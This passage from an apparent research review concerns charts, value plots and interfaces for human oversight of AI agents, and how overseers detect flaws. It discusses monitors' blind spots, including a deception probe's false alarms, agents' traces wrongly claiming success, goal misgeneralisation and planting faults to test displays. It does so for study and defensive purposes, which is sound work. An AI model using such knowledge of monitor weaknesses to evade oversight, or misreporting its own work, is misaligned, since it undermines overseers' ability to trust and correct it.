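The last bar of the waterfall runs to the left and ends at 52, the network's estimate. A force plot puts all the contributions in a single row, with the positive ones on one side of the estimate and the negative ones on the other.

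Collaris and colleagues compared these charts in two experiments with 546 people in total. In the first, 267 participants used two of the three charts to answer questions about a model that predicts house prices: which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and what several features did together. The table shows the chance that a typical participant would answer correctly, calculated from the study's fitted statistical model.

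| Chart | Most important features | Direction of the effect | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Overall, the waterfall plot was no better than the bar chart, even for combined effects, which it was designed to show. The force plot did worse, mainly when it was the first chart a person saw. People who had already used one of the other charts may have learned from it how to read a force plot.

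The second experiment tested redesigned charts on another 279 people. The waterfall chart now ran from top to bottom, and the force plot had its positive contributions on the right. Neither change led to a notable improvement. Collaris and colleagues found little evidence that the best chart depends on a person's visual skills or experience with AI. They tentatively recommend bar charts because these are simpler and work just as well.

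Some mistakes had nothing to do with how the explanation was drawn. When the researchers asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants expected it to rise or fall, but SHAP values don't contain this information. The +26 at the stairwell is the contribution of the current distance. It doesn't show how the estimate would change if the customer were farther away. These questions counted towards the middle column of the table, which partly explains its low scores.

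The scale can also mislead people. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), some participants complained that they found SHAP charts misleading because the bars were long even when every contribution was small. This is the same problem as rescaling a value map for every frame.

### Six charts of an unfair loan model

A chart that people read correctly may still not help them notice that the model is flawed. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a loan model trained on census data. The model approved 24% of men in a test set but only 1.4% of women. Participants saw the model's decisions in seven scenarios, based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In one scenario, a man and a woman differed only in sex, and the model approved only one of them.

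In the first part, 438 people each saw one of six types of explanation. Four showed how much each feature contributed to the decision: the SHAP waterfall plot, the SHAP force plot, LIME's bar chart, and ELI5's coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles used a separate graph for each feature to show how the output would change if only that feature changed. Anchors gave examples and a rule in words that was enough to determine the decision.

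Participants answered questions about the decision and the features behind it, and rated how fair they found the model and how much they trusted it. The table shows the average totals over all seven scenarios.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
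| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two charts that people understood least also had the most trust and the least perceived bias. But most of the comprehension questions asked about feature contributions, which only the other four charts show directly. The information therefore changed along with the drawing, as in most of the agent studies. Among those four charts, comprehension and trust don't follow a clear pattern.

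Participants with better comprehension tended to report lower trust, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). Kaufman and colleagues then tested whether perceived bias explained this. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.63 fewer points of trust per point of comprehension. After the analysis adjusted for perceived bias, comprehension had no measurable relation to trust.

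Three follow-up experiments with another 380 people were meant to establish cause and effect. The first added exact values to the ceteris-paribus profiles, which appeared when the user pointed at a feature. The second kept the chart the same but replaced the model with a fairer one. The third kept the unfair model and compared a busy chart that had extra graphs for each feature to a simplified one that had no axes. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

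| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Busy chart instead of simplified one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

### Does understanding a biased model cause distrust?

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a clearer chart causes people to notice the bias, and that noticing it causes them to trust the model less. All three experiments support this, but they don't prove the whole causal chain.

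The experimenters controlled the chart and the model but only measured perceived bias. Someone who dislikes automated decisions may call a model unfair and also distrust it, without either opinion causing the other. The questions also overlap, since participants judged whether the model was fair for one measure and whether it was accurate for the other. The charts could also have affected trust in some other way, for example by looking more or less professional.

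The study's p-values are also a problem. They are below 0.001 for effects of about 0.2, but each group had only about 75 people. Values this low would make sense if the analysis had counted each person's seven scenarios as separate observations, even though one person's answers tend to be alike. With each person counted once, a difference of 0.20 between groups of 75 has a p-value of about 0.2. This check is rough because averaging each person's answers removes some noise and would make the effects somewhat larger.

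By this standard, two results are still convincing: exact values improved comprehension, and people trusted the fairer model more. But the second result comes from changing the model, and the fairer model was also of a different type and slightly less accurate. When only the drawing changed, the differences in trust were −0.26 and +0.20, which could easily be chance. The −0.26 result is also less reliable because the group without exact values came from the earlier survey.

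An earlier study, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), provides better evidence that perceived bias reduces trust. People chose between two investment models. One paid men and women the same return, while the other paid more on average but favoured one gender. In one experiment, 209 people saw bar charts of the returns, some with a warning that a model was unfair. Without a warning, they chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. That share rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was wrongly placed on the fair one.

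Here the experimenters changed what people believed about bias, and people's trust changed accordingly. A warning of bias lowered trust even when it was false and the chart beside it showed equal returns, so people can distrust a policy without understanding it.

The same study tested whether the display format alone can change trust. Among 1,326 people, those who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that printed numbers make it easier to calculate the difference between men's and women's returns, while bars draw attention to the largest return. A second experiment, with 410 people and fewer combinations of returns, slightly reversed the result (41.0% for text and 42.7% for bars). The display format can therefore affect trust, but the effect depends on the numbers shown.

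Distrust doesn't always lead to better decisions either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. When the model used gender directly, bars showing each feature's contribution helped people recognise the unfairness. But people who saw the bars predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who didn't see them.

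Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the bias could work through the borrower's university. When it did, the bars didn't help people notice it, and their decisions still became less fair. People made fairer decisions when they saw the bars and also learned about the bias. An overseer could likewise notice a flaw in a policy and still go along with its next action.

People who understand a model better shouldn't always trust it less. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The two findings are compatible, because someone who understands a good model has reason to trust it more. To test this, researchers would need to show people a fair and an unfair model, each with a clear and an unclear chart. Kaufman and colleagues compared the two models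 only with a clear chart.

Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory just because its features included sex and age. Such false alarms are a reason not to favor a chart merely for making people more suspicious.

### From single predictions to policies

These results apply best to displays of a single state. At the stairwell, reward bars of +76 for deliveries and −24 for falls have the same form as a SHAP bar chart. Plain bars are therefore a reasonable default, and a waterfall would probably add little. Asking what would happen if something changed is less of a problem with Q-values, since true Q-values describe the effect of a single different action.

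All of these experiments used static charts, but an operator sees the estimates change as the robot moves and has to compare the current value with a remembered one. The upward drift in word ratings suggests that people can also come to read a colour differently with experience, so the same red might look more alarming at the end of a shift than at the start. Experiments with static charts can't show how strong this effect would be.

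The larger difference is that a policy's flaw may lie in a sequence of actions. The loan model's bias was visible in a single comparison between a man and a woman, but a policy can look sensible in every state and still fail. Suppose the robot moves from crossing A to crossing B because it estimates a value of 52 for that move and 50 for the next best. At B, it estimates 52 for moving back to A and 50 for the next best move. There are no rewards on the way and no discounting, so the two estimates of 52 are consistent with each other. But the robot goes back and forth forever and never delivers anything, so the true value of both moves is zero.

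A chart of the contributions at A could make the move to B look reasonable, and a chart at B could do the same for the move back. Someone who saw only one crossing at a time could fully understand each chart and trust the policy more as a result, which is the opposite of what happened with the loan model. The flaw is obvious only if the display shows the two moves together or traces the robot's path.

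## Case reports from value displays and agent-monitoring interfaces

Developers often plot value estimates over a whole run to see a sequence of actions together, and some publish the plot when it reveals something odd. These case reports describe faults that arose in real work rather than faults an experimenter planted. But the developers knew their systems well and could design whatever display they liked, so their success is little evidence of how well someone unfamiliar with the system would do with the same display.

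### Advantages of taps on a phone

*Digi-Q* compares four critics, the networks that estimate its phone agents' Q-values. For several screens, the researchers plotted each critic's advantage for an action and compared it with a human judgement of whether the action made progress, since useful actions should have positive advantages.

Only the full method's advantages agreed well with the human judgements. The Q-values of the critic with two ready-made models hardly changed with the action. Another critic, built on a general model for images and text, could distinguish some actions but not taps in different places. The advantages from the last critic, which learned from the total reward of each recorded run, were often wrong.

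The choice of which quantity to plot mattered a lot here. Suppose a critic gives three taps Q-values of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70 on a promising screen, and 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 on a dead end. A curve of Q over the run would rise and fall with the agent's prospects, and most viewers would think the critic worked. Subtracting the state value V removes the value shared by the three taps and leaves advantages smaller than 0.01.

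Even an advantage plot could hide this fault if every panel had its own scale, because tiny advantages would then fill the panel. A fixed reference line would prevent that. On the shopping tasks, the policy learned only from actions with an advantage above 0.05, so a line at 0.05 would show that this imaginary critic gives no action a large enough advantage for the policy to learn from.

The plots are a weak basis for judging a critic, though. The researchers are inconsistent about which critic ignored the action. They name the one with two ready-made models when they discuss the plots, but the one built on the general model when they discuss success rates. The critic with two ready-made models also trained the better policy, which succeeded on 47.6% of the shopping tasks, compared with 31.9% for the other.

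For a separate comparison, the researchers labelled 483 states by hand and counted how often a critic's advantage had the right sign. This is a much better test than a few examples. But they first shifted each critic's advantages to average zero and scored only the sign, so a critic with advantages of 0.001 and −0.001 could still get a perfect score.

### Spikes in a game agent's value

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the predicted probability of finishing the level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), researchers at OpenAI plotted this estimate frame by frame and drew coloured circles on the game image to show which objects had raised or lowered it. The circles were based on attribution, which divides an output among the parts of the network that contributed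 to it.

The researchers didn't search the curves by eye. A program looked for frames where things turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted, using

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one step. The factor $\gamma\lambda$ was about 0.95, so later surprises count for less.

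At one point, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the surprise was +3 and then −3. The total is about 0.15 for the frame before the jump and −3 for the jump itself, so the filter picks out the right frame. The circles then showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another frame, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a saw.

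Averaging the estimates over ten frames would have hidden both errors by shrinking the jump to 0.3 points and the fall to 0.9. A video wouldn't have revealed them either, because neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

The researchers also checked whether the circles were right, which is rare in this kind of work. They edited the network to make it blind to the saws their display had identified, then ran it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other losses hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible in the game, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. So the display had found a real saw detector but missed other ways the network detected saws.

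The most worrying case for an overseer is a value curve without spikes. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, so someone checking for odd jumps would prefer this curve to the original one. But the network had apparently memorised how many steps were left, and the circles fell on irrelevant background objects. The two agents trained this way finished nearly every training level, but only 62% and 64% of new ones.

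### Arrows in a maze

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The team placed the mouse on each free square, recorded the probability of each move and drew the result as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down.

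In several mazes where the cheese was not in the top right corner, the arrows led past it towards that corner. In one of them, the mouse headed for the corner from a square only three steps from the cheese. A replay could easily fail to show this, because it records a single path and the network's moves are partly random. The arrows show how the mouse would tend to move from every square, including those it rarely reaches.

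Opposite moves cancel out in these arrows, as they do in the Racetrack tool's aggregated glyph. Turner and colleagues knew about this weakness but considered the arrows good enough for judging behaviour by eye.

Earlier work on goal misgeneralisation had already described this fault in networks of this kind. The team expected to find two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner, and dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They realised only later that the network's behaviour was more complicated. The arrows had shown this from the start, so a better drawing probably wouldn't have helped.

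Turner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on another 2,000. In every maze, the mouse had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. Using four distances, the model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the published maps to show both tendencies, which makes the network look worse than it usually was.

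### Value curves for robots

Robot researchers now often publish a value curve beside a video of the robot. In *PF-RL* (2026), the curve flattens or falls when a robot misses its grip or lets an object slip, then rises again once the robot makes progress. *LaST0.5* (2026) shows a similar pattern and describes a sudden drop as an accurate early warning of failure. The few curves shown make this plausible, but establishing accuracy would require counting false alarms and failures that came without a drop.

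Some value curves keep rising while the robot makes a mistake. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how researchers train the models. Many learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. For a successful demonstration with $T$ steps, the target value at step $t$ is $t/T$. Suppose the operator fumbles a block at step 200 of 400 and takes 20 steps to recover. The target rises from 0.50 to 0.55 over those 20 steps, so the network learns to treat fumbling as progress.

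Qin and colleagues marked when each correction began, then trained a new model, ReTVL, to give that moment a lower value than the moments before and after it. The table compares ReTVL with three other models on 20 new runs for each of four tasks. A perfect score is 1.

| Value model | Tells successful runs from failed ones | Rates the robot's state before a mistake above its state when the correction starts |
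|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.844 | 0.329 |
| Robometer | 0.964 | 0.086 |
| RECAP-Value | 1.000 | 0.296 |
| ReTVL | 1.000 | 0.740 |

RECAP-Value looked perfect when tested only on whole runs, but it usually failed to assign a higher value to the robot's state before a mistake than to its state when the correction began. In those cases the estimate didn't fall, so no colour scale or type of chart could show a drop.

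ReTVL had an advantage in this test because it had learned to lower its value estimates at exactly these moments. The results with real robots are more convincing. Robots that used its values to decide which parts of the demonstrations to imitate succeeded in 80% of 80 trials, compared with 63% for RECAP-Value and 41% for plain imitation. But the model learned from mistakes that a person had noticed and corrected, so its value curve may still rise during mistakes that people overlook.

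Scores can also be too low or too high. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that can judge a robot's progress from video. The model gave two points out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked, and five to another that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the monkey belonged. A person can see both errors in the video, so a display should show the robot's final position next to the score.

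Other researchers plotted Q-values to confirm that a system worked. In *Hume*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) placed a robot's candidate movements on a two-dimensional map, with stronger colours for higher Q-values. Movements from human demonstrations all fell in the high-value area, which the researchers took as proof that the estimates were reasonable. This is weak evidence, because the network had learned its values from demonstrations. The map also reduces long sequences of movements to two dimensions, so two very different sequences can appear in the same place.

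In a more extreme example of misleading values, some very strong Go programs have kept estimating an almost certain win in positions that were already lost. Their estimates fell sharply only shortly before the loss became obvious. Until then the estimates were consistent from move to move, so a plot of them looked normal.

### Misses and false alarms

Published successes can't show how many faults a display misses. If a display exposes four faults, its developers have the same four cases to publish whether it misses one other fault or 400. The CoinRun researchers could estimate part of what their display had missed only because they compared their edited network with a game in which the saws were actually invisible.

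Case reports are just as uninformative about false alarms. A large surprise can result from a wrong prediction by the network or from bad luck. At the warehouse crossing, a fall after an estimate of 52 gives a surprise of −152, whether the true risk was 24% or 70%. Researchers who had to inspect 200 suspicious frames to find two errors might still consider the filter a success, but an operator who had to stop a robot 200 times for two real faults would soon turn the filter off.

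Researchers can count misses and false alarms only if they know the right answers in advance. A few studies of language-model agents meet this condition, although the people who watch these agents usually see text instead of values.

### Checking the work of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent operates a web browser for someone, for example to order food or compare prices. It typically leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

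In the first study, participants gave three tasks to an agent called Magentic-UI and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Many participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

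The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. The checklist also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

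Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. The warehouse robot that shuttles between two crossings fails in the opposite way, since each move looks sensible and only the whole sequence is wrong.

The final study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that combined the checklist with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click led to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

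| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants raised two fewer false alarms. They caught the same number of errors as before, about 15% faster, and were much more confident when they were wrong. For an overseer, that added confidence is a bigger drawback than the speed is a benefit, because someone who feels unsure about an answer may check it again.

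With so few people, none of these differences is certain. The effect on time was −0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no gain in speed. The effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

The green ticks are a likely reason for the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. The checklist accurately displayed a wrong claim, as an accurate drawing of the robot's estimate of 52 would. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

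The participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the interfaces, and few people would take that much trouble with everyday tasks. A finished product would also have to generate the checklist automatically, which would add errors.

### Alerts for people who watch drones

People who monitor several machines at once can't read long records, so they rely on alerts. Too many alerts distract them or teach them to ignore the display. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used reinforcement learning to decide when an alert is worth the interruption. In their simulation, one person watches four delivery drones, each with eight readings such as battery level, wind speed and whether its rotors work. The program can highlight any of the 32 readings, and at each step it receives the reward

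$$R = -\sum_i w_i \, |x_i - b_i| - 500\,h$$

where $x_i$ is the true value of reading $i$, $b_i$ is what the simulated person believes it to be, $w_i$ is its importance and $h$ is the number of highlights on the screen.

The rotor reading is either 1 or 0 and has an importance of 100, so the program loses 100 points for each step in which the person doesn't know that a rotor has failed. It loses 500 points for each highlight. If a highlight works within one step, it improves the score only when the person would otherwise have stayed unaware for more than five steps, so the program has to learn which changes people will soon notice anyway.

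The researchers trained the program using a model of where people look on a monitoring screen. In one example, a drone was flying in dangerous wind just as its rotor started working again. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated person looked at the wind speed first and then at the rotor, and the program removed the highlight. A simple rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily.

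In other situations, the program stayed silent when an alert would probably have helped. The researchers looked at examples but did not compare the program's hits and false alarms with those of a simpler rule. No real person has used the alerts yet, although the researchers plan to test them with people. The simulated person learns the correct value of a reading by looking at it, so the model leaves out the errors people make with colours and small marks.

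A learned alert of this kind requires someone to decide beforehand which readings matter. It could warn an operator of a failed rotor, but not that a drone's policy overestimates the value of a route, unless a reading measured that error.

### Colouring words by an internal probe

Some people who work on AI safety propose colouring each word of an agent's text by a probe's score, so that an overseer with only seconds or minutes could look for suspicious patches without reading everything. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and estimates, for example, how likely it is that the model is being deceptive. One version would show two probes' scores at once, using hue for one and saturation for the other.

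A demonstration chat window colours the words of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by their score on a deception probe. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people catch more deception with this display than with plain text or a list of the highest-scoring passages. Similar tests also seem to be missing for related ideas, such as having a model add emojis to show its current activity or drawing hundreds of agents as a swarm of coloured particles.

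In the perception experiments, people spotted an odd hue quickly, which suits scanning, but word length and neighbouring words distorted how they read coloured text. Pairing saturation with hue could also cause problems, as pairing it with lightness did.

The probe's false alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose it wrongly marks 1% of harmless words in red. An honest trace of 1,000 words would then contain about ten red words. If a dishonest trace of the same length contains a five-word deceptive phrase and the probe marks four of those words, the total is about 14. Honest traces would vary by about three red words either way, so the number of red words would hardly distinguish the two. The overseer would have to notice that four of the red words are close together, and even that wouldn't help if the probe also marked whole harmless phrases in red.

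## Choosing an oversight display and testing it with planted faults

No published experiment compares bars with colours for displaying flawed policies, but designers of oversight displays still have to choose between them. They can draw on experiments with plain charts and a few studies of learned agents, and use arithmetic where these leave gaps. The tables below apply this evidence to the seven policy flaws, using the example of the warehouse robot, whose returns always lie between −100 and 100.

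### A display for each flaw

| Policy flaw | Quantity to show | Scale | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action in one region | Chosen action and share of recorded runs that end in a fall | Fixed, 0 to 100% | Arrow of constant size, with colour for the falls |
| Indecision | Action gap | Its own, such as 0 to 20, the same for every state | Length of a single bar |
| Overestimation | Observed return minus estimate | Fixed, −200 to 200 | Length of a bar on either side of zero |
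| Estimates outside the possible range | Every Q-value beyond the limits | −100 to 100, with the exact number printed for anything beyond | Large mark in a distinctive hue |
| Q-values that ignore the action | Advantage of each action | Fixed across states and snapshots | Bars with a reference line |
| Coherent pursuit of a wrong goal | Value split by type of reward, beside the robot's path | One scale for all reward types | Labelled bars, and a line for the path |
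| Decline after further training | Change in observed return between the old and new policy | Fixed, −200 to 200 | Bars, with side-by-side replays of the largest changes |

| Policy flaw | Fault most likely to stay hidden | Cheap safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action in one region | A fault where no recorded run went | Print the number of runs, and start some in rarely visited states | Extrapolation from case reports |
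| Indecision | A wrong action with a comfortable lead | Print the probability that the leading action is better | Experiments on plain charts |
| Overestimation | A bad estimate for an action the policy never takes | Force some runs to take the second-best action | Search experiments on plain charts; the use for returns is extrapolation |
| Estimates outside the possible range | A wrong estimate inside the range | Automatic alarm, and a separate marker for clamped values | Arithmetic for the alarm, a pop-out experiment for the mark |
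| Q-values that ignore the action | Clear advantages that favour the wrong action | Alarm if advantages stay near zero almost everywhere | Extrapolation from one set of published plots |
| Coherent pursuit of a wrong goal | A goal that no designer thought to label | Run the policy in changed surroundings | Experiments with learned agents, with mixed results |
| Decline after further training | Harm in states that nobody compared | Run both policies from every state and show the worst change | An experiment with learned agents for the choice of states; the bars are extrapolation |

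The advice to replay the largest changes has the best support, because Solomon and colleagues tested it on people who had to accept or reject an updated policy. The advice to show the action gap as a single bar comes next. Nothelfer and Franconeri's experiments support it, but their charts had nothing to do with policies. The advice on Q-values that ignore the action has the weakest support, because it is based only on the *Digi-Q* plots.

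Showing all seven displays at once would make the screen unreadable. An engineer who certifies the robot could start with a map of how often runs from each crossing ended in a fall, with a large mark wherever a program has found a problem. Clicking on a crossing would open the bars for its Q-values, action gap and observed return. An operator with only a few seconds probably needs just the marks and the robot's next move. This layout is also an extrapolation, so it needs testing with people before anyone relies on it.

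### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose two versions of the display go through such a test. Engineers using display A report 80% of the flawed policies and 20% of the sound ones as flawed. With display B, they report 90% of the flawed policies and 50% of the sound ones. Engineers catch more flaws with B, but perhaps only because they are quicker to report any policy as flawed.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that each policy gives the viewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed policies look worse on average, but some sound ones look bad too, and the viewer reports a flaw whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The simplest version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes, treats the impressions from sound and flawed policies as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between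 their centres, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$. The response criterion gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A viewer with a negative $c$ reports flaws readily, and one with a positive $c$ is reluctant.

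| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| $d'$ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 |
| $c$ | 0 | −0.64 |
| Real alarms if 1% of policies are flawed | 3.9% | 1.8% |

Display A therefore discriminates better. If its users lowered their threshold until they also caught 90% of the flaws, they would wrongly report 34% of the sound policies, compared with 50% for users of B. This calculation assumes that the curves have equal widths. A careful test would also ask for confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms trade off at several thresholds.

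### When flaws are rare

If 100 of 10,000 policies are flawed, as in the last row of the table, Display A produces 80 hits and 1,980 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

If the engineers using display A set a threshold strict enough for half of their alarms to be real, they would catch only 6% of the flaws. To catch 80% of the flaws with half of the alarms still real, they would need a display with a $d'$ of about 3.25, nearly twice A's.

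The best threshold also depends on what the errors cost. If $p$ is the share of flawed policies, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{FA}}$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, then the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

With 1% of policies flawed, display A's criterion of zero is optimal if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for a robot that could fall down a stairwell onto someone. If both errors are equally bad, the optimal criterion $c^*$ is 2.7, and the engineers should report almost nothing.

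People don't set their thresholds with this formula, and they tend to miss more targets when targets become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that earlier research consistently attributes this effect to the criterion and not to $d'$. The effect occurs in radiologists and airport security officers as well as in novices.

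If a shift in the criterion caused the whole rise from 7% to 30%, the same shift would cut display A's hit rate from 80% to about 46% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 4%. A display that does well in a test where half the policies are flawed could therefore miss more than half of the flaws in real use.

Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which rarity made people more reluctant to report, but only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In a mammogram task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report. When a warehouse operator raises a false alarm, a colleague who checks the robot will soon discover it, but a miss may stay unknown until the robot falls. This imbalance could make the operator even more reluctant to report.

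### Studies that treat oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Their paper provides a framework, and other researchers have measured detection. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reported two online experiments on how well people caught errors in information an AI system had extracted. One varied what people read beforehand and the other varied how the screen presented the information. Both changes affected detection.

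An interface can also change the criterion without measurably changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. Some participants had no help, some saw an AI recommendation, and others explored the evidence with tools that made no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

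Recommendations made people more inclined to see a theme. The criterion fell by 0.19 with a plain recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. It didn't change clearly for people who only explored the evidence, although they spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation. For display A, a shift of 0.34 towards reporting would raise hits from 80% to 88% and false alarms from 20% to 31%.

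Benk and Miller found no significant difference in sensitivity ($d'$) between the groups. But each person solved only 20 puzzles, half of them as training, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. They also conclude that expertise gives no protection, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. The participants were laypeople whose knowledge of word puzzles varied, so this is weak evidence about engineers.

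A similar experiment planted errors but used language models instead of people as overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each flawed recommendation broke exactly one of the customer's requirements, and a customer review that revealed the problem was always available. Across 4,551 judgements, the researchers varied only how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work and whether each customer review was labelled with its restaurant's name.

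When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, more detailed claims of checking raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%, while the hit rate stayed at 99% or above. Adding the names cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third of what they had been. Labels matter for human overseers too, because an alarm that reads "estimate too high" is hard to check if it doesn't identify the crossing and the action. But the extra detail hardly affected two of the five models, and people may differ from all five.

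The paper's claim that $d'$ stayed flat is less well supported. A hit rate of 100% makes $d'$ infinite, so Chen and colleagues used a standard correction that slightly lowers a perfect score. With about 285 flawed recommendations at each level of detail, the correction turns 100% into 99.8% and gives a $d'$ of about 2.7, close to what they report. Ten times as many judgements, all correct, would have given about 3.3. The reported $d'$ therefore depends on the size of the experiment as much as on the models' ability, so a test of displays needs faults that people sometimes miss.

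Chen and colleagues also weighed misses against false alarms. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the more detailed claims prevent seven misses but add 105 false alarms, so they are worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the recommendations were flawed, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

### Planting the faults

A researcher who wants to test a display can plant faults by editing the value estimates or by corrupting the training. Editing gives exact control over the fault. For example, raising the estimate for one action to 1,000 at five crossings creates impossible values and makes the robot take that action. Replacing every Q-value with the state's $V$ plus a little noise creates Q-values that differ between actions only by noise. But edits can leave traces that real faults don't have, such as a sharp border around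 the five crossings.

Faults produced by spoiling the training look more natural. The researcher could train the robot with a railing around the stairwell and then remove the railing, or place every customer near the exit so that the robot learns to head for the exit. But training doesn't always produce the intended fault, so the researcher has to run every policy and confirm that the flawed ones act badly and the sound ones don't.

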